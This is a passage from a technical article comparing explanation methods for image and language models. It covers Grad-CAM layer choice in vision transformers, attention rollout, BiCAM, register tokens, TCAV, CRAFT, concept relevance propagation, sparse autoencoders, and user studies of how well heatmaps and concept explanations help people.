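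The ambiguity also affects comparisons between methods. For their Grad-CAM baseline, Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map, which they described as the best way they had found. Their results compare their method with one of many versions of Grad-CAM.

### When the map comes out blank

The choice of layer can also leave the map blank. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token. After the last attention block, the patch tokens can't affect the output, so their gradients are zero. If Grad-CAM computes its weights from those gradients, the weights and the map are zero too. Before that block, the gradients needn't be zero, because the class token can still attend to the patches. The same trained network can therefore produce a blank map or a detailed one, depending on where within the last layer the software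 reads the activations.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, encountered a blank map with a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny. They had trained it to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, and they applied Grad-CAM to its last layer. The deletion and insertion tests gave these results on 198 wafers:

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
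|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |

Jia and colleagues describe the blank map as expected for a network without convolutions, and conclude that explanations work better when they are based on the operations that a network uses to pass on information. The zero gradients explain the result more simply. If the map was blank on most wafers, its ranking of pixels was arbitrary, and a score close to random would be expected. In that case, the result shows that this layer was a bad choice, but doesn't show how Grad-CAM would have done at another layer.

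They do have other evidence for their view. The class token's attention in the last layer alone scored 0.367 on deletion (lower is better), averaged over three training runs, compared with 0.211 for full rollout, so following attention through all the layers helped on this task.

However, rollout's lead over the convolutional networks' Grad-CAM maps depended on the test. Those results came from setting pixels to zero, the value of the wafer's background. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, rollout's deletion score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693, behind the 0.559 of a ResNet's Grad-CAM map. On photographs of manufactured objects, rollout had the worst deletion score (0.770) among the four networks' standard methods, even though its maps overlapped most with the actual defects.

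The study also included Swin-Tiny, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and keeps its tokens in a grid that shrinks from stage to stage. On the photographs, the Grad-CAM maps for Swin-Tiny and both convolutional networks outperformed those from RISE, the random-masking method, while ViT-Tiny's rollout maps did worse than RISE's. This suggests that Grad-CAM depends less on convolutions than on keeping a grid through to the end of the network.

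### Evidence for and against a class

Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, adapts class activation maps to attention more directly. The attention block gives the class token a weighted sum of values, Σ_j a_j v_j. If g is the gradient of the class logit with respect to this sum, patch j contributes

a_j · (g · v_j).

This is gradient times activation, applied to what each patch sends to the class token. In the zebra and elephant example, the scores are 1 and −0.5, and BiCAM keeps the negative score as evidence against "zebra". BiCAM adds the scores over all heads and the last 8 of 12 layers. It also evens out the attention weights before using them, so its scores no longer match the contributions exactly.

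Su and Luo tested the maps by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from least to most important and once in reverse. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve for the first order minus the area under the curve for the second. The LRP row is the method of Chefer and colleagues, and AGCAM also weights attention by gradients.

| Method | ImageNet, least important first (higher is better) | ImageNet, most important first (lower is better) | ImageNet, faithfulness | VOC, two classes, faithfulness |
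|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

BiCAM has the best total, but AGCAM is slightly better at finding the most important patches on ImageNet. BiCAM's lead on ImageNet comes entirely from ranking the unimportant patches better. Keeping negative scores probably helps with this, because methods that set them to zero can't tell a harmful patch from an irrelevant one. The much larger gap between rollout and the other methods on pictures with two classes is expected, because rollout's map ignores the class.

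BiCAM's settings favoured locating objects over faithfulness. On VOC, using the last 8 layers instead of all 12 raised the overlap with labelled objects from 0.284 to 0.370 but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.475 to 0.463. Su and Luo attribute the gain in overlap to leaving out noise from early layers, but the drop in faithfulness suggests that those layers may also have held information about which patches the network needed.

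### Patches that store something else

All these maps draw a token's score at the position of its patch, which can be misleading. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that in large, well-trained vision transformers, a small share of patch tokens had far larger values than the others. These tokens mostly sat on uniform background, such as sky, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show.

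Linear probes on these tokens were worse than probes on ordinary tokens at recovering the patch's position and pixels, but better at classifying the whole image. The networks had apparently learned to store global information in the tokens of uninformative patches. If the class token attends to such a token, an attention map will highlight the corresponding patch, which may be empty sky. The map shows the attention weight correctly, and the token may well matter to the answer, but the sky in that patch doesn't.

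Darcet and colleagues gave the networks a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Networks trained with registers used them for storage, and the large values disappeared from the background, which made the attention maps much smoother. This requires retraining the network, but in 2025 Nick Jiang and colleagues found a method that leaves the weights unchanged. They traced the large values to a small set of units in the trained network and redirected those units' activity to one extra token while the network ran.

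Registers make a map of the patches easier to read, but they also hold part of the evidence, so the map leaves out whatever the class token gets from them. To trace that information back to its source, we again need a method that follows it through the earlier layers.

### Tokens in language models

A language model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, so an explanation has to trace that state back to the words of the prompt. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so early tokens are available to more positions than late ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the beginning of the text unless researchers corrected for it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance methods have to assign relevance to a token's position as well as to its content.

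*AtMan* (2023) found that rollout did badly on models that generate text. The AtMan method suppresses a model's attention to one input token at a time and measures how the output changes, so it is a perturbation method that acts on the intermediate layers instead of the input. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, it reached an average precision of 73.7% in finding the passage that contains the answer, compared with 23.1% for rollout. For models that also accept images, rollout put large false peaks on the last two image patches, which may be another effect of the restriction on attention.

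Rollout's low score may be partly due to how the AtMan study adapted it. The study appended the answer to the prompt and collected the attention from those positions, which ignores the probabilities that the model assigned. The test also assumes that the model drew its answer from the labelled passage. A large language model may instead answer from what it learned in training, in which case a faithful map need not mark that passage.

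## What does a heatmap leave out even when it uses the intermediate layers?

A heatmap built from a deep layer shows where the network found evidence, but not what it detected there. In VGG-16, a class activation map reduces the 512 activations at each position to a single score, which doesn't show whether the evidence is fur, an ear or a collar. Du and colleagues criticized input-level methods for ignoring the semantic information in deep layers. Class activation maps use that information to calculate their scores but don't show it to the user.

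Suppose two dog classifiers each have one channel for fur texture and one for ear shape. On one photograph, both channels have an activation of 3 at the dog's head and 0 elsewhere. The first classifier gives the fur channel a weight of 1 and the ear channel a weight of 0, and the second does the reverse.

| | Fur network | Ear network |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of fur at the head | 3 | 0 |
| Contribution of ears at the head | 0 | 3 |
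| Heatmap score at the head | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap score elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the head if someone shaved the dog | 0 | 3 |

Both heatmaps are correct, and they are identical. Covering the head with a grey square wouldn't distinguish the networks either, because it hides the fur and the ears together. The difference between the networks matters even to someone who cares only about outputs, since they would classify a shaved dog differently.

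*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The heatmaps marked the eyes of three people whom the network placed in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. A closer analysis suggested that the network had responded to large irises in the child, the visible white of the eye in the young adult, and wrinkles in the oldest person. The paper describes this as the difference between "where" and "what".

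### Testing for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose the concept. Their method, TCAV, can test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the activations of both sets at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, called the concept activation vector, points towards "striped".
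3. For each zebra photograph, calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The final score uses only the sign of S, so a weak influence counts as much as a strong one.

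Even a set of unrelated pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically with 500 different sets of random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a result from one GoogLeNet layer, where dots had seemed important for zebras. Wherever the vectors passed, stripes were the most important of the textures tested.

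They also trained networks on pictures with a class name written at the bottom, sometimes the wrong one. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. But a TCAV score describes a whole class and doesn't show where in a picture the concept appears, so it complements a heatmap rather than replacing it.

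### Splitting feature maps into parts

*Decom-CAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the parts of a heatmap separate. It multiplies each activation by its gradient, as HiResCAM does, but doesn't add up the channels. It arranges the products in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each position, then uses singular value decomposition to find the few spatial patterns that account for most of the table. Each pattern becomes its own heatmap. In the paper's examples, one map marks a cat's ear and another marks the red cross on a hospital ship.

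The method then tests each map by blurring the rest of the image and combines the maps according to how much they raise the class score. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the combined map's highest point fell on the right object 86.9% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Grad-CAM. This score evaluates the combined map, so it doesn't show whether the separate maps mean anything.

Decom-CAM also can't separate features that occupy the same place. If one network in the example above used both fur and ears, their rows in the table would be identical, and the decomposition would merge them into one pattern.

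*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), can separate such features because it compares many images. It cuts crops from pictures that the network assigned to the same class, and some of these crops will show fur without ears. It averages each crop's activations over all positions and approximates the resulting matrix A as

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept, a fixed pattern across channels, and U contains the amount of each concept in each crop. If two concepts are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 5) contains 2 of the first and 3 of the second. A person works out what a concept is by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

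To find out which concepts the network uses, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and runs the later layers on the result. A concept's importance is the share of the output's variance that would remain if all the other concepts stayed fixed. If the output were 3M₁ + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the random numbers, the importances would be 0.9 and 0.1. Removing concepts in order of importance lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. CRAFT can also trace each concept back to the pixels, which gives one heatmap per concept.

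In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when clearing snow. An ordinary heatmap of the same photograph did not identify these concepts.

### One map per channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, adapts LRP to produce a heatmap for a single channel. It sends relevance down from the class score to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. If the rules stay the same, the maps for all the layer's channels add up to the ordinary LRP map, so CRP shows each channel's contribution separately. The maps share any weakness of the LRP rules, including the insensitivity to later layers that Sixt and colleagues found.

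CRP shows what a channel represents by displaying the pictures in which the channel received the most relevance, cropped to the important region. The usual method is to display the pictures that activate the channel most, but the network may not have used the channel to classify those pictures.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. CRP found channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the most relevant feature was the dotted pattern on the bird's body. In another network, four channels responded to buttons and keys in the same part of a picture. Two responded to round buttons, which counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop".

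### Sparse autoencoders

CRP assumes that one channel corresponds to one concept, but the results of Gu and Tresp suggest that a concept is often a direction across many units. Sparse autoencoders look for such directions automatically. An autoencoder converts a layer's activations x into a longer list z and then reconstructs them:

z = σ(Wᵀx + b), x̂ = Dz + b′.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps nearly all the entries of z at zero. Each column of D is a feature, and a sum of a few features approximates each activation vector. A layer may represent more things than it has units, so one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Because z has more entries than the layer has units, each of these things can have its own entry.

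Mateusz Pach and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the image-text model CLIP. Images that activated the same autoencoder feature had more in common than images that activated the same CLIP unit. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) train two autoencoders on CLIP, one that finds 8,192 features in the patch tokens and one that finds 2,048 in the whole-image representation. They also train a table of weights that predicts each whole-image feature from a few patch features, for example "bird" from features for wings and heads. A linear classifier then uses the whole-image features, so an explanation can trace a class to a feature and then to parts of the picture. This classifier reached 78.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one trained on CLIP's original representation.

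Suppressing the single feature that best matched a snake's body, only within the body's outline, lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. However, the change reached the prediction through the table of weights that the researchers had trained, not through CLIP's own layers. The result therefore shows which features the rebuilt classifier uses, but CLIP may combine them differently.

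Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, apply the idea to language models and use features rather than input positions as the main unit of explanation. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of sparse features, holds the attention weights fixed, and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". A heatmap over the prompt could mark "Dallas" and "capital", but it couldn't show "Texas", which isn't in the prompt. The graphs don't explain why the model attended to particular words, and they include error terms for what the substitute fails to reproduce.

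### Who chooses the concepts, and who names them?

A concept-based explanation depends on choices that the user of the method makes. The user chooses the example pictures for TCAV, the number of concepts for CRAFT, and the size of the list for an autoencoder. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that several pairs of U and W may fit the same activations, although their results varied little between runs.

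In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the example pictures affect the heatmap. Their system asks a language model for typical attributes of each class, such as a hornbill's yellow beak, and uses a segmentation model to find them in photographs. A concept's vector is the average activation of its segments minus the average for other concepts. The final heatmap combines these vectors with LRP. When they built the vectors from whole pictures instead of segments and kept the network and the rest of the system the same, the insertion score fell from 59.2 to 57.0 and the deletion score worsened from 8.3 to 10.6.

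Taking the concepts from a language model adds another risk, because its list describes what a class should look like and may omit features the network uses. With CRP, Achtibat and colleagues found a VGG-16 channel that responded to faint white watermarks, which the network used to recognise safes, mops and can openers. A list of a safe's typical attributes would be unlikely to include watermarks.

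A feature's name can also be misleading. Achtibat and colleagues found that the watermark channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so "watermark detector" describes only part of its function. Benou and Riklin Raviv point out that an automatic naming method may call a feature for licence plates "car" because it compares the feature with descriptions of whole pictures. Their method compares individual patches with the candidate names. In a survey covering 15 features, the 32 participants preferred its labels.

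A concept may be absent from the layer that supposedly represents it. Gu and Tresp calculated vectors for textures, materials and colours in VGG16. The pictures closest to the texture and material vectors showed the right textures and materials, but those closest to the colour vectors didn't show the right colours.

The best way to answer these objections is to remove a feature and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, and removing random features doesn't change it, the feature matters to the prediction whatever it is called. Achtibat and colleagues did this for the picture of a safe by switching off up to 20 channels that responded to the watermark. The channels contributed to the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. Such a test can confirm that a feature has an effect, but a person still has to judge what the feature represents.

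### Do people understand networks better?

In the captions experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heatmaps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study is evidence against those heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people do better with concepts, because Kim and colleagues didn't show anyone TCAV scores.

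Achtibat and colleagues directly compared five explanation methods. They trained two networks, one of which learned to rely on a black border around the picture. For each method, a separate group of 25 people saw explanations and decided whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
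| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP had a clear lead, but the question was about a border, which has a location, so an ordinary heatmap could in principle have answered it. CRP's advantage may come as much from separating the maps or adding examples as from identifying concepts. Participants also knew which flaw to look for.

Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, and integrated gradients and LRP the clearest. Those who saw integrated gradients were also the most confident, although they did little better than guessing. The extra information in CRP therefore made the explanation harder to read but more useful, and relying on users' preferences would have led to the wrong choice. Interactive displays might make the extra information easier to handle. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tests mock-ups for a bird classifier in which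 pointing at a concept in a bar chart marks its place in the photograph with a dot.

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. The tasks were to tell huskies from wolves with a biased network, to classify leaves by features that are hard for untrained people to spot, and to tell two kinds of fox apart in cases where the network often failed. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds. ACE is an older concept method that groups image segments by their activations.

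| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's locations and CRAFT's concepts helped about equally, and concepts with locations helped most. On leaves, CRAFT beat the plain gradient by only about one point. On foxes, none of the explanations clearly helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation.

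The groups for the concept methods had 22 to 32 people each. The study reports a total of 84 for the husky task, but its three groups add up to 76. It lists new participants only for CRAFT and ACE, so the heatmap results presumably come from the earlier, larger study whose design it follows. Differences between the two sets of participants could explain some of the gaps in results, but are unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between CRAFT and Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves.

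In a more recent study by Elisha and colleagues, 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with a third concept method, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Participants recognised ConEx's concepts more easily, but the study didn't include ordinary heatmaps or ask anyone to predict the network's answers.

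None of these experiments asked people to correct a network. Benou and Riklin Raviv give one example of a correction. Their classifier mistook a bicycle's water bottle for a disc brake, and strengthening a feature named "flask" in the region of the bottle corrected the answer. This shows that people can steer the classifier through its features, but whoever made the edit already knew the right answer, so it doesn't show that the explanation helped anyone find the error.
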